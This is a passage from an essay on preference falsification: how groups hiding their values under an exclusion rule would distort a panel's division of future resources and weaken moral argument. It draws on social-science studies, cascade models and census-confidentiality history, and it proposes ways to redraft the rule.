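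A small shift in the average can do this much damage because people shift by different amounts. If every student had added one point to her real opinion, a reader could have subtracted it. Employers make a similar correction when they read faint praise in a letter of recommendation as criticism. Braghieri describes two ways this correction fails. In "pooling", students with different opinions all give the same approved answer. In "scrambling", students differ in how much they care about their image, so a 7 may come from a candid student who thinks 7 or from a nervous one who thinks 4, and the reader can't tell which.

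A panel would probably receive the same bland declaration about art and family from many groups. A few might admit to "some interest in contentment", which could mean a mild taste or an obsession described cautiously.

Braghieri then asked 656 other students to guess what their peers privately thought. Orlando reports that they tended to take public answers at face value unless somebody drew their attention to social pressure. In the 2021 version, students who saw the public answers predicted the average private ones fairly well, but most failed to realise that political ideology largely determined who was hiding. Moderates and conservatives had changed their answers in public much more than liberals had. The gap between the two camps was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so anyone who believed the public answers would have thought the camps more alike than they were.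 Panel members would presumably be more suspicious than undergraduates, but they too might know that groups were hiding their values without knowing which groups.

These students risked only some awkwardness with strangers, far less than a group would risk in front of the panel. Braghieri also points out that he measured only a downside of social pressure, and that limiting what people say can have benefits.

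### Misjudging the neighbours

People also use what others say and do to decide how to live. According to Braghieri's summary, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women joining the labour force. The researchers told some of the men, chosen at random, the true level of support, and the married men among them became more willing to let their wives take jobs.

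The men who got the information were chosen at random, so the information very likely changed their minds about their wives working. Their views on women working in general may not have changed. The result also doesn't prove that anyone had falsified a preference, since men who never discuss a subject can misjudge one another without lying. But a government that judged these men's values by their conduct would have overestimated the opposition to women working, a mistake that harmed the women.

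The contentment group's neighbours might be making the same mistake. Each may find the group merely odd but believe that everyone else finds it repellent. If so, an accurate count of the neighbours' opinions might make the group safer and more candid.

Publishing the number of groups that admit to cruelty in an anonymous survey could also embolden the groups that the drafters want to keep out. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Donald Trump's rise and his victory in the 2016 election made people more willing to express anti-immigration attitudes in public. They suggest that the result revealed how common those attitudes were.

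### Misallotted shares and missed trades

None of these studies involved dividing anything up, so any conclusion about a settlement is an inference from them. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size and 100 planets. Eighty groups love art and gardens, and 20 love contentment, but only five of those 20 say so. In this version the panel excludes nobody.

The damage depends on how the panel divides the planets. If it creates zones, each governed for one way of life, it will set aside 95 planets for art and five for contentment, and 15 groups will live under rules that suit other groups. If it gives each group its own planet to use as it likes, the mistake is much less serious, because the 15 can quietly live as they wish.

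Which planets they get still matters. Suppose only 60 of the planets are suitable for gardens. Ninety-five groups have asked for one, so the panel draws lots. About nine garden planets then go to groups that have no use for them, instead of to genuine art lovers, who never hid anything.

Trade could fix this if each group knew what the other valued. Suppose a garden planet is worth 10 to an art group and 4 to a contentment group, while a planet near a dim star is worth 2 to the art group and 8 to the contentment group. If the lottery gives each group the planet it values less, a swap would raise their total value from 6 to 18. (Adding up different groups' values is questionable, but both groups gain from the swap either way.) However, nobody will propose the swap while the contentment group claims to love gardens.

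Hiding can also produce trades that shouldn't happen. A neighbour might offer to build the contentment group an opera house in return for some of its quieter land. The group must either accept something it doesn't want or explain why it is refusing. If it accepts, everyone else will see a successful moral trade, while the group privately thinks the trade has made things worse.

### Agreement as evidence

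Hiding can also mislead people about ethics itself. If nearly everyone agreed after centuries of reflection, people might reasonably take this as a sign that they had found the truth, or at least a goal that all could support. Suppose 95 of the 100 groups end up professing a love of art. The arguments may have convinced all 95, or only 60, with the other 35 pretending. If the groups would profess the same thing in both cases, their agreement can't help anyone tell which one happened.

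In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) analysed an adviser who has useful information and wants exactly what the decision maker wants. Because the decision maker suspects that some advisers are biased, the honest adviser has a reason to avoid any advice that a biased one would give. Morris found that if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information at all. She may care partly because she wants people to listen to her next time.

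In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether people in the future will converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it. People with very different worldviews already agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence for such convergence, partly because people have strong practical reasons to conform. Someone who voices a very unusual moral view risks public disapproval and may find it harder to cooperate or trade with others. Conflict also becomes more likely when groups express very different views. Some of today's agreement may therefore exist because agreeing is convenient.

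Their historical examples include countries that abolished slavery under pressure from Britain and peoples who adopted the religion of their conquerors. Abolition shows that a view can spread through pressure and still be right. Pressure makes universal agreement weaker evidence that everyone was persuaded, but it isn't a reason to think the view is false.

Moorhouse and MacAskill would be cautious about present moral agreement even if everyone were candid. People agree about health partly because it helps with almost any goal, and that agreement may break down once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may still diverge. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Conformity is only one of several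 reasons to discount present agreement, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how much to discount it.

The argument for discounting moral agreement as evidence was about society in general. An exclusion rule would presumably increase the discount, since it would penalise some kinds of moral disagreement just when people hoped to learn something from agreement. By the same reasoning, open dissent would count for more, because a group that says it loves contentment at the risk of losing everything is very probably sincere.

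### Ten people and a revolution

False agreement can also collapse very quickly. Kuran illustrated this with ten people living under an unpopular government. Their thresholds for joining a protest, as percentages of the ten, are:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests whatever the others do, so open dissent stands at 10 percent. The next two would join at 20 percent, so they stay silent. Then something minor happens to the second person, such as a humiliating afternoon in a government office, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, which raises dissent to 20 percent and prompts the third person to join. The fourth follows, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only the last person, whose threshold is 100, does not join.

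If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same incident would have raised dissent only to 20 percent. Before the incident, the two societies had average thresholds of 47 and 48, and each had one open dissenter, so an observer who counted protesters couldn't have told them apart. If all nine protesters in the first society were sincere, eight of them had been hiding their views, and the true share of dissenters was nine times the share who had dissented openly before the incident.

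Kuran used this reasoning to explain the events of 1989. For decades, millions of people in Eastern Europe had publicly supported communist governments they privately disliked. Some even helped to vilify dissidents they admired. Silent critics far outnumbered open ones such as Václav Havel. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and several of the region's governments collapsed one after another, at a speed that surprised almost everyone.

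The theory explains the surprise well, but it is hard to test. The Soviet Union had also become unwilling to send in troops, which made protest safer for everyone at once. The theory can treat this as a drop in everybody's threshold, but then almost any event could count as the spark once a revolution has happened. Kuran accepts that his theory can't predict when a revolution will come. He argues that revolutions will still surprise us, even with better research, as long as people hide what they want, and that anyone who could predict them accurately would prove him wrong.

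The count may also be wrong after a revolution. Kuran notes that people who had been happy with the old order then have a reason to claim they were always secret reformers, so some of the nine protesters may have switched from one pretence to another.

### A reversal after the division

Eastern Europeans could act on what they learned about one another in 1989 by holding elections and writing new constitutions. Groups that learned what others valued only after the future had been permanently divided would have fewer options.

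The division might even cause the reversal, because making shares irrevocable would lower every threshold. If each of Kuran's original thresholds fell by 20 points, with a minimum of zero, three people would speak immediately and the other seven would follow.

How much this would matter depends on the terms of the agreement. If groups own their planets outright and may exchange them, the contentment groups could announce what they really want and start swapping. They would have lost some time, and perhaps a few bargains that depended on settling in a particular order. If the agreement binds each planet to its declared purpose, the groups would be much worse off. Most might be maintaining galleries they had all requested out of fear, and they could stop only by breaking the agreement or getting everyone's consent to change it.

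Swapping planets wouldn't reverse joint decisions, such as a ban on creating certain kinds of minds. It also wouldn't help groups with nothing to swap. Suppose the panel had excluded the few openly contented groups, partly because nearly everyone claimed to find them repellent, and most of the other groups later admitted that they had never minded them. Every planet would already have been allotted, so the excluded groups would have to hope that somebody gave them one.

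## How hiding weakens moral argument

Suppose someone at a hearing asks the contentment group whether people without ambition get bored. The group could answer unusually well, because its founders gave up their careers 40 years ago and it has records of what happened to them. Most became calmer and stayed that way, while a few grew listless and left. But the group claims to love art and the growth of knowledge, and it would struggle to explain why it has such records, so its spokeswoman replies that she imagines people would get very bored.

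### Hiding the reasons along with the value

The spokeswoman has misrepresented what she knows as well as what she wants. Kuran argued in his 1995 book that people usually falsify what they know to support a falsified preference, because it is hard to hide a preference while displaying the reasons for it. If the spokeswoman praised ambition and then presented 40 years of evidence that people do well without it, the panel would wonder why she had collected that evidence. She could have censored herself by declining to answer, but refusing such an easy question might also have looked suspicious.

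The records also contain evidence against contentment, and the group has to hide that too. People who have tried to live by an unpopular value often know more than anyone else about what goes wrong with it. So both the critics and the defenders of contentment lose some of their best evidence.

People also withhold reasons on questions of fact. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Kuran, Mounk gives the example of the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. Leading American publications dismissed it early in the pandemic and kept ignoring it as supporting but inconclusive evidence accumulated. Then New York magazine published a long article about it, and several other publications followed within weeks. Mounk thinks journalists had been afraid of looking like cranks. Some may have found the evidence weak, but that would not explain why so many changed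 course at once. Kuran adds that people who took unpopular positions early in the pandemic, such as warning about the harm of closing schools, got little credit when others came to agree with them. If that is typical, people have little reason to speak first even when they expect to be proved right.

### From unthinkable to unthought

The laboratory theory recovered quickly, while many people who had heard the arguments for it were still around. An idea that stays hidden for longer may not recover. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argues that beliefs people treat as unthinkable tend to disappear from a society's stock of ideas, and he describes two ways this happens.

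People of the same generation rely on what he calls social proof, taking what others appear to believe as evidence of what is true. If everyone who knows a good argument for contentment keeps quiet, their neighbours hear only arguments against it and reasonably conclude that there is nothing to be said for it. The next generation inherits a question that looks settled, and people seldom think about such questions. By then, defending contentment doesn't occur to anyone, so nobody needs to suppress the idea.

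Kuran distinguishes hard beliefs, which rest on observation, inference or analysis, from soft beliefs, which rest on social proof alone. The founders of the contentment group have a hard belief that people can live well without ambition, because they tried it. A granddaughter who has only heard relatives say so in private has a soft belief, and she may drop it when everyone else she meets says the opposite. But her neighbours' belief that contented people get bored is also soft, and they might drop it just as easily if somebody produced the records.

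Even a small loss in each generation adds up. Suppose the group stays the same size and each generation passes on 90 percent of what it knows about the case for contentment. After ten generations, members would know 35 percent of it, and after 50, about half of 1 percent. A long reflection of 10,000 years would last about 400 generations at 25 years each. Even if each generation passed on 99 percent, less than 2 percent would remain at the end. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores written records, people who rediscover an argument, and the possibility that people may live for thousands of years. Still, it suggests that a longer reflection won't necessarily consider more arguments if people hide some of them from the start.

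Kuran's theory is hard to test because an idea nobody thinks of any more leaves little trace. Historians are more likely to find ideas that people wrote down and kept.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

In about 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay against punishing it. He examined the supposed harms one at a time. He answered the claim that such acts made men weak by pointing out that they had been common among the Greeks and Romans, who fought well. He also argued that if men deserved punishment for these acts because they reduced the population, monks deserved a worse one. He thought the real motive for the law was disgust, and he did not consider disgust a good reason to punish anyone.

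Bentham never published the essay, and his notes show that he feared what would happen to anyone who defended these acts, including being suspected of committing them. Golman's account of stigma fits this case well, because a reader couldn't have known whether Bentham objected to cruel and pointless punishments or had something to hide.

The essay did not appear in print until 1978. Parliament had legalized sex between men in private in England and Wales 11 years earlier, so the argument became available to scholars only after the question it was about had been settled.

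This was self-censorship rather than preference falsification, and the effect of Bentham's silence is hard to judge. The essay might have changed nothing in 1785, and the scandal might have ruined his chances of reforming other laws. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalisation without needing his manuscript, partly because it thought private morality was not the law's business. But people had debated the subject for most of two centuries without one of the most thorough arguments anyone had written about it.

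The manuscript survived partly because its author was famous and wrote a great deal that others wanted to preserve. An obscure clerk with the same thoughts in 1785 would probably have left no surviving record of them. The case shows that fear can keep a good argument out of a debate for a very long time, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

### What everyone else loses

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that when heretics keep quiet, nobody discusses their opinions fairly and thoroughly. Bad opinions may stop spreading, but they don't disappear. Mill thought the greatest harm fell on people who were not heretics, because they stop following their own thoughts for fear of reaching a conclusion they would not be allowed to hold. Under an exclusion rule, a group that really does love art might likewise avoid thinking hard about contentment, in case it found the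 arguments convincing.

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) that social pressure against sharing evidence is likely to leave people with a lopsided part of the evidence that exists. In his example, three engineers look after a dam. All three know that the materials are right and that the structure is sound, which are two reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: unusually heavy rain, a faulty spillway, or a badly maintained outlet pipe. All the reasons have equal weight. Local politicians are proud of the dam, so nobody wants to criticise it, and each engineer keeps her worry to herself. Each counts two reasons against one and concludes that the dam will hold, although together they know three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold.

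An engineer who knows about the pressure should be less confident, even if she can't guess what her colleagues are hiding. Joshi compares her to somebody who draws ten marbles from the top of a jar, eight blue and two red. Normally, this would be good evidence that most of the marbles in the jar are blue. But if the jar has been shaken and the red marbles are heavier, they will have sunk, and the sample is much weaker evidence.

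A panel that has heard eight arguments against contentment and two for it is in a similar position. If people share every argument against it but only a fifth of those for it, there are actually eight against and ten for. If they share half of those for it, there are eight against and four for. As with the count of groups, the panel can't tell from the hearings alone what fraction people are keeping back. Arguments also differ in strength, so even a correct count wouldn't show which side has the better case.

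Pressure can also stop people from looking for evidence. As Joshi points out, physicists in 1859 had very good reasons to believe Newton's theory, but it later proved wrong in some circumstances. If criticising Newton had been a disgrace, Einstein might have chosen another subject. Similarly, a young psychologist who wants her group to get a share may decide not to study whether contented people live well.

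Joshi objects to pressure that depends on a person's conclusion and ignores the quality of her reasons. Other pressure can help. Scientists who publish sloppy statistics suffer for it, for example, and this improves the evidence. An exclusion rule applies the harmful kind of pressure because it bars a group for its values, however good its arguments are. By Joshi's reasoning, a panel that enforces such a rule should be less sure that the values it condemns are bad.

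How far confidence should fall depends on what other evidence there is. Joshi accepts that independent grounds can restore confidence, and they surely do in the case of cruelty. People know a great deal about cruelty from its victims, and that knowledge would hardly change if cruel groups felt free to explain themselves. The case against contentment rests much more on what outsiders imagine.

### A model of false consensus

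The engineers went wrong because they didn't share their reasons. Economists have shown that a whole society can go wrong this way even when everyone is rational and nobody lies. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private piece of evidence that is more likely right than wrong, and sees what those before them chose but not why.

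Ann follows her own evidence. If she adopts, Bob can work out that her evidence was favourable. He adopts if his evidence is favourable too, and tosses a coin if it isn't, because the two pieces cancel out. If both adopt, Carol should adopt even if her own evidence is unfavourable, since theirs probably outweighs it. The next person then learns nothing about Carol's evidence from her choice and is in the same position she was, so everyone after her copies the first two. This is called an information cascade. If each person's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, the cascade ends up on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. If people could also see one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right choice.

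Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026), in *Moral Inversion*, add a reward for saying the approved thing, which they call an expressive payoff. They aim to explain how the public can come to blame the victim of a wrong and applaud the culprit. In France in the 1890s, for example, a court condemned Alfred Dreyfus as a traitor while the real spy went free to public applause. "Endorsement reward" is a clearer name for the payoff, because Kuran's "expressive utility" is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks, and this reward tempts people to say something else.

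Suppose the question is whether people live well or badly without ambition, and the approved answer is "badly". People speak in turn. Each knows what earlier speakers said and has some private evidence of her own. She gains 1 if her answer is true, and a further v if she says "badly", whether or not it is true. She therefore says "well" only if she thinks the probability that it is true is at least

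(1 + v) / 2

With no reward, she needs to be 50 percent sure. With a reward of 0.2, she needs to be 60 percent sure.

Everyone knows about the reward and allows for it. Discussion becomes uninformative once the public evidence is so one-sided that even the strongest private evidence couldn't change what anyone says. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, and the strongest private evidence is four times as likely under one answer as under the other. Without a reward, discussion stops being informative when a well-informed observer's belief in "well" falls to 20 percent or rises to 80 percent. With a reward of 0.2, it stops at 27 or 86 percent. The reward therefore reduces the evidence needed to make everyone say "badly" and increases the evidence needed to make everyone say "well".

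These stopping points determine how often the consensus is wrong, provided that beliefs stop exactly at them and don't jump past them. A rational observer can't predict which way her own belief will move, so her possible final beliefs must average out at the 50 percent she started with:

27.3 × w + 85.7 × (1 − w) = 50

where w is the probability that everyone ends up saying "badly". This gives 0.61. In 27.3 percent of those cases "badly" is false, so a false consensus on it arises in about 17 percent of all cases. Since "badly" is false in half of all cases, the chance of this consensus when it is false is 17 out of 50, or 33 percent.

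| | No reward | Reward of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone says "badly" when it is false | 20% | 33% |
| Chance that everyone says "well" when it is false | 20% | 11% |
| Chance that a consensus on "badly" is true | 80% | 73% |
| Chance that a consensus on "well" is true | 80% | 86% |

Rewarding people for reaching the approved consensus makes that consensus more common and less trustworthy. They reach the other consensus less often, but it is more trustworthy when they do, because they have given up the reward.

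The students in Braghieri's study tended to take public answers at face value, but the speakers in this model know exactly how large the reward is and interpret every statement correctly. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the reward affects what people say in the same way as a shared prejudice would. A reward of 0.2 produces the same sequence of statements as if everyone had begun by thinking that "well" had only a 40 percent chance of being true. So telling people to allow for social pressure, though sensible, would not be enough to prevent false consensus, because an observer who corrects for the pressure still can't recover evidence that nobody revealed.

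### When a larger reward does less harm

Gradwohl and colleagues found that a larger reward does not always make things worse. When the reward is small, saying "badly" is fairly strong evidence that the speaker has reason to think so. When it is larger, listeners know that she might have said it just for the reward, so they learn less from it and may keep paying attention to their own evidence for longer.

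In their example, most people have strong evidence, which is right 90 percent of the time, and the rest have moderate evidence, which is right 75 percent of the time. With a reward of 3/7, if the opening speaker says "badly", everyone after her says the same, because they can tell that her evidence was unfavourable. With a reward of 7/13, an opening speaker with moderate, favourable evidence would also say "badly". Her statement is then too weak for the next speaker to disregard her own evidence, and the group settles on "badly" only if more unfavourable evidence comes along.

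The improvement is small. The chance of a false consensus on "badly" falls from 16.3 to 15.6 percent, and the reliability of that consensus rises from 85.7 to 86.3 percent. Raising the reward further, to 3/4, makes things much worse than at the start. If the first speaker said "badly", that would again settle the matter, and the first speaker would say it 36 percent of the time when it is false.

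The exception can't occur if evidence becomes steadily rarer as it becomes stronger, because beliefs then approach the stopping points gradually and never jump past them. Moral argument is probably closer to this case. Most people who think about contentment have a few suggestive experiences, and hardly anyone has something close to proof. So the usual result seems the safer guide, and a drafter shouldn't increase the pressure to conform in the hope that listeners will discount what they hear.

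The model leaves out much of what the panel would face. Its speakers all get the same reward, but contentment groups have far more to lose than art lovers by saying "well". The model's speakers also speak only once and give no reasons. Letting people explain themselves would help only if they dared to do so truthfully.

### Whether there is a truth to find

A consensus can be false only if the question has a correct answer. The Dreyfus case had one, because he either had or hadn't passed secrets to the Germans. Whether people live well without ambition is partly a factual question about boredom, health and regret. But two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether contentment is the best life.

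Some philosophers think such disagreements have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If they are right, the model applies fairly directly. Others think moral views express or depend on people's own attitudes. On one version, the right view for a person is the one she would reach after reflecting in a way she approves of. She can still be wrong about where her reflection would lead, and may need other people's arguments to find out. But as Forethought points out, people start from different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, so there may be no single answer that everyone would reach. "The chance of a false consensus" would then have no clear meaning for society as a whole.

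Hiding arguments could still do damage in that case, and the figures in the table wouldn't measure it. A group that never heard the case for contentment might settle for a future it would otherwise have rejected.

### Whether somebody else can make the argument

The contentment group's silence may not matter, because a philosopher can argue for contentment without wanting it for herself. Advocates have often spoken for those who can't speak for themselves. Ord's vegetarian, Victoria, for example, could make a good case for chickens.

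Arguing a position for the sake of argument may be less effective than sincere disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking in groups than having someone play devil's advocate. One possible reason is that people who know an opponent is playing a part don't expect to change her mind or worry that she has seen something they missed. But these were short laboratory discussions, and we can't infer from them how philosophers would respond to a good book over several decades.

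Sincere advocates have also brought about much moral progress. According to Forethought, societies reduced discrimination and cruelty against many groups because those groups organised, protested and argued on their own behalf. It adds that this won't work for animals, or for digital minds designed never to complain. The contentment group falls between these cases because it can speak but has a strong reason not to.

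Outsiders may also be afraid to speak. Bentham could have published his essay without admitting to anything, but he kept it unpublished because suspicion would have fallen on anyone who made the argument. A philosopher who belongs to a group with a share at stake might also stay silent. If she does speak, she can offer arguments, but without records she will have to guess whether people without ambition get bored.

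So outsiders could replace some of what the group withholds, mainly its abstract arguments. They are less able to replace its experience.

### Whether AI advisers can fill the gap

If the long reflection takes place after people have built AI systems much more capable than themselves, they might not need anyone brave enough to defend an unacceptable value. Someone could ask an AI for the best case for contentment, for example. Forethought thinks it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can and come up with arguments that people might never have thought of. Each person could also have billions of simulated versions of herself reflect for millions of years from different starting points.

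An AI adviser could help a great deal with arguments that people no longer think of. It isn't limited to what its user's grandparents were willing to discuss, unless its designers trained it to avoid the same subjects. It might also let a frightened group explore its values in private.

But people have to want such advice. Forethought suspects that many would reject the results of open-ended reflection, or would allow it only within limits set by what they already believe. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Even someone who listens may not be persuaded by an argument she would accept only after a million years of thought. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. An exclusion rule would give people another reason to ask only safe questions, especially if they thought the panel might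 see the answers.

An adviser also can't pass on evidence that nobody has given it. If the contentment group hides its records from everyone, an AI system might predict what they contain, but the panel would have to decide how far to trust the prediction. If the system learns what people value from what they say and do, it may conclude that the group loves museums and spend a million simulated years working out how to build better ones.

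Some writers on AI and human values also worry that people who habitually hide what they want lose the ability to reason from it, and would then explain their values poorly even to an adviser they trusted completely. This may be true of some people, particularly those who have pretended since childhood. It can't be true of everyone, since Bentham argued clearly in private for a view he dared not publish.

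AI advice therefore seems a better remedy for missing arguments than for missing testimony. How well it worked would depend on whether groups could consult an adviser without the panel finding out.

### Whether silence keeps harmful values from spreading

The remaining objection is that some arguments are better left unheard. Groups that want suffering for its own sake can't recruit anyone if they have to keep quiet, so a rule that silences them may be worth having even if it also silences some harmless arguments.

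There is evidence that open expression makes a harmful view more acceptable. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Trump's rise made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. In another experiment, their participants judged a person who expressed a xenophobic view less harshly if the view was popular where that person lived. This suggests how a norm can break down. As more people express a view, others judge them less harshly for it, and still more people express it. The experiments don't show that anybody became more xenophobic. But Valentim found that a radical-right party's success attracts more politicians to it, which suggests that the number of active supporters can grow too.

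Joshi accepts part of this objection. If a weak study links a vaccine to autism, experts may know that better studies have found no link, while most readers don't. Discouraging people from spreading the weak study can then leave everyone better informed. But Joshi says the experts must be free to disagree with one another, because otherwise nobody can rely on what they agree about. It is harder to say who the experts on contentment are, but if they are the people who have tried it, the rule silences them.

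Joshi (2024) argues in *The Censor's Burden* that silencing people demands more certainty than disagreeing with them. Suppose Benazir has some evidence for a claim, Carol is sure the claim is false, and Arturo has no opinion. Carol's belief may be entirely reasonable. But if she stops Benazir from sharing her evidence with Arturo, she is also betting that nothing Arturo knows would combine with it to make a good case. A justified censor, Joshi argues, would need good reason to believe both that the view they are protecting is true and that no future evidence could seriously challenge it. He concludes that most real attempts at censorship fail this test. A panel that shaped a reflection lasting thousands of years would have to be confident about a very large amount of future evidence.

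Withholding evidence can also affect beliefs on other subjects. Joshi calls this problem epistemic spillovers in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. The contentment group's records might help somebody decide how to treat chronic restlessness, or whether a person who can no longer pursue any goals may still have a good life. A panel that considered only territory would be unlikely to count these losses.

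These replies are much stronger when the value in question is contentment than when it is cruelty. Hardly anyone expects future evidence to show that torturing people for fun is good, and making that view respectable could be disastrous. If a rule could silence only the groups that hold that view, moral argument would lose very little.

The rule also silences harmless groups. In the example with 1,000 groups, all 20 groups with a forbidden value hid it, but 50 of the 100 harmless dissenters hid their values too. Whether silencing the 20 is worth losing the 50 depends on how persuasive the 20 would have been and how much the 50 had to teach. The panel can't know either in advance. The benefit of silencing the 20 may also be temporary, because they all got their shares by lying and won't need to persuade anyone else once they have planets of their own.

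## Writing a rule that gives honest groups less reason to hide

In the example with 1,000 groups, the rule excludes none of the 20 groups it is meant to stop, and half of the harmless dissenters lie out of fear of it. Its drafters therefore have little to lose by rewriting it. They could make six changes. Nobody has tried any of them on groups seeking a share of the long-term future, so the case for each is an inference from what governments, firms and individuals have done.

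### Exclude conduct rather than belief

The drafters could judge groups by what they do rather than what they value. The rule might bar any group that threatens others, creates victims, or drugs people without their consent. The contentment group does none of these things, so it could say what it loves without breaking the rule. The rule could also forbid anyone to accept payment for refraining from cruelty, which would remove the reward for claiming to value it.

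Threats are the most obvious conduct to ban. Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires some sacrifice. One reason is that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. But Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

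The main objection to a conduct rule is that a group may show its cruelty only when it is too late to act. A cruel group has every reason to obey the rule until it owns a planet, and if shares are irrevocable, nobody can then take the planet back. The panel could hand over territory in stages, or keep the power to reclaim it. It should use that power only against the listed conduct, not against false declarations, so that a dissenter that had once lied about its values could safely stop lying. Reclaiming territory also requires somebody to inspect it and step in, which may be impossible in a distant galaxy. There, the drafters may have to choose between judging beliefs and accepting the risk that a cruel group will gain territory.

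They might try to act earlier by treating preparations as conduct. It is reasonable to ask about a warehouse full of sedatives, but less reasonable to ask about a library of books on sedation, and a speech in praise of calm only expresses a belief. A conduct rule is failing when the panel starts to call speeches preparation. A reviewer could check for this by counting how many exclusions rest on something a group did to somebody and how many rest on something it said.

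### Define the forbidden value narrowly and publish rulings

If the drafters keep a rule about values, they can at least make it clear. "Destroying other people's capacity to choose" might cover a lot. A narrower version would bar only groups that want people outside the group to lose that capacity against their will. The contentment group plainly doesn't want that, so this version wouldn't bar it.

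Some doubtful cases would remain, such as the children the group raises to want nothing. The panel could rule on these before anyone applies, publish its reasons, and answer questions from lawyers acting for unnamed groups. Tax authorities similarly rule in advance on transactions that taxpayers describe. If Schauer was right that uncertainty makes people fear penalties meant for others, each clear ruling should make speaking seem less risky to a harmless group.

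Would-be sedators can read the rulings too, and will describe their plans in words the panel has already approved. A narrow definition will also miss any terrible value that nobody thought of. The drafters could amend the rule when they discover one, but every amendment would remind harmless groups that what counts as unacceptable can change.

The drafters could test whether the wording is clear by asking several lawyers to apply it separately to the same invented groups. If the lawyers often disagree, real groups can't be expected to predict the panel's verdict. If the panel ruled clearly in favour of contentment and an anonymous survey then found as many groups hiding it as before, those groups would probably be afraid of their neighbours rather than the wording, as Penney's account of conformity suggests. In that case, further redrafting wouldn't help.

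### Separate the count from the decision on eligibility

The panel can find out how many groups value contentment without using the declarations that decide whom it excludes. A separate body could ask groups about their values by secret ballot and give the panel only the totals. Groups should also be able to wait until the panel has declared them eligible before they ask for particular planets, because a request for dim stars could reveal which group values contentment.

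Government statisticians worked out a similar separation more than a century ago. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, distinguish administrative data, which identify people so that an agency can tax, pay or regulate them, from statistical data, which concern totals and patterns. American officials realised that businesses wouldn't report accurately if regulators or tax collectors might see their answers, so they promised confidentiality and later extended the promise to ordinary people.

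Before the 1910 census, President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxes, the army or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. But during the First World War, officials used the answers to investigate and prosecute people who had failed to register for the draft. The confidentiality law covered only economic data, and members of the Wilson administration argued that Taft's proclamation didn't have the force of law.

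In 1929 Congress made the promise law, forbidding anyone to use census information to the detriment of the person it concerned. *Discussion*, by Anderson and Seltzer, describes how this protection ended. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies sought access to individual answers. The Census Bureau, under its director, Austin, opposed them, and the government dropped the idea, partly because it would have discouraged people from answering the 1940 census.

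Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to remove the protection within days of taking over. He supported a bill that passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, he proposed an executive order but didn't get it. He then arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942 and set confidentiality aside.

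By then the government had ordered Japanese Americans to leave the West Coast, and it went on to imprison them in camps. The bureau supplied tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some places block by block. The tables named nobody, but officials could use them to find Japanese American neighbourhoods. Such figures, which Anderson and Seltzer call "meso data", fall between national totals and individual records and are detailed enough to target a group.

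The bureau also gave out names. In August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the bureau complied within seven days. HeraldNet puts the number of people at 79. The official reason for the request was that, 17 months earlier, a man on a train to a camp had told another passenger that they ought to have the guts to kill President Roosevelt. He had since entered hospital with schizophrenia.

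The disclosure was legal at the time. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947, and for decades the bureau maintained that it had never released names. It had no record of doing so. Anderson and Seltzer eventually found the memos among the papers of the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau.

The government had treated ancestry as a sign of disloyalty, much as a frightened panel might treat a love of contentment as a sign of plans to sedate people. Some officials objected at the time, including J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, who argued that nobody had made the security case for mass evacuation. People who answered the 1940 census could not have known that their answers would become available two years later. The legal promise of 1929 lasted 13 years, and a promise made before a long reflection might have to last for thousands of years.

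Officials can also break a confidentiality law that is still in force. Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reports a judge's finding that the IRS, the US tax authority, illegally gave taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that many times. The government is appealing. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reports that in a separate case, decided two days earlier, an appeals court refused to halt the agreement under which ICE had asked for information on about 1.28 million taxpayers. Penalties may deter officials from disclosing information, but they can't undo a disclosure. FedScoop reports a warning in another ruling that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face severe civil and criminal penalties.

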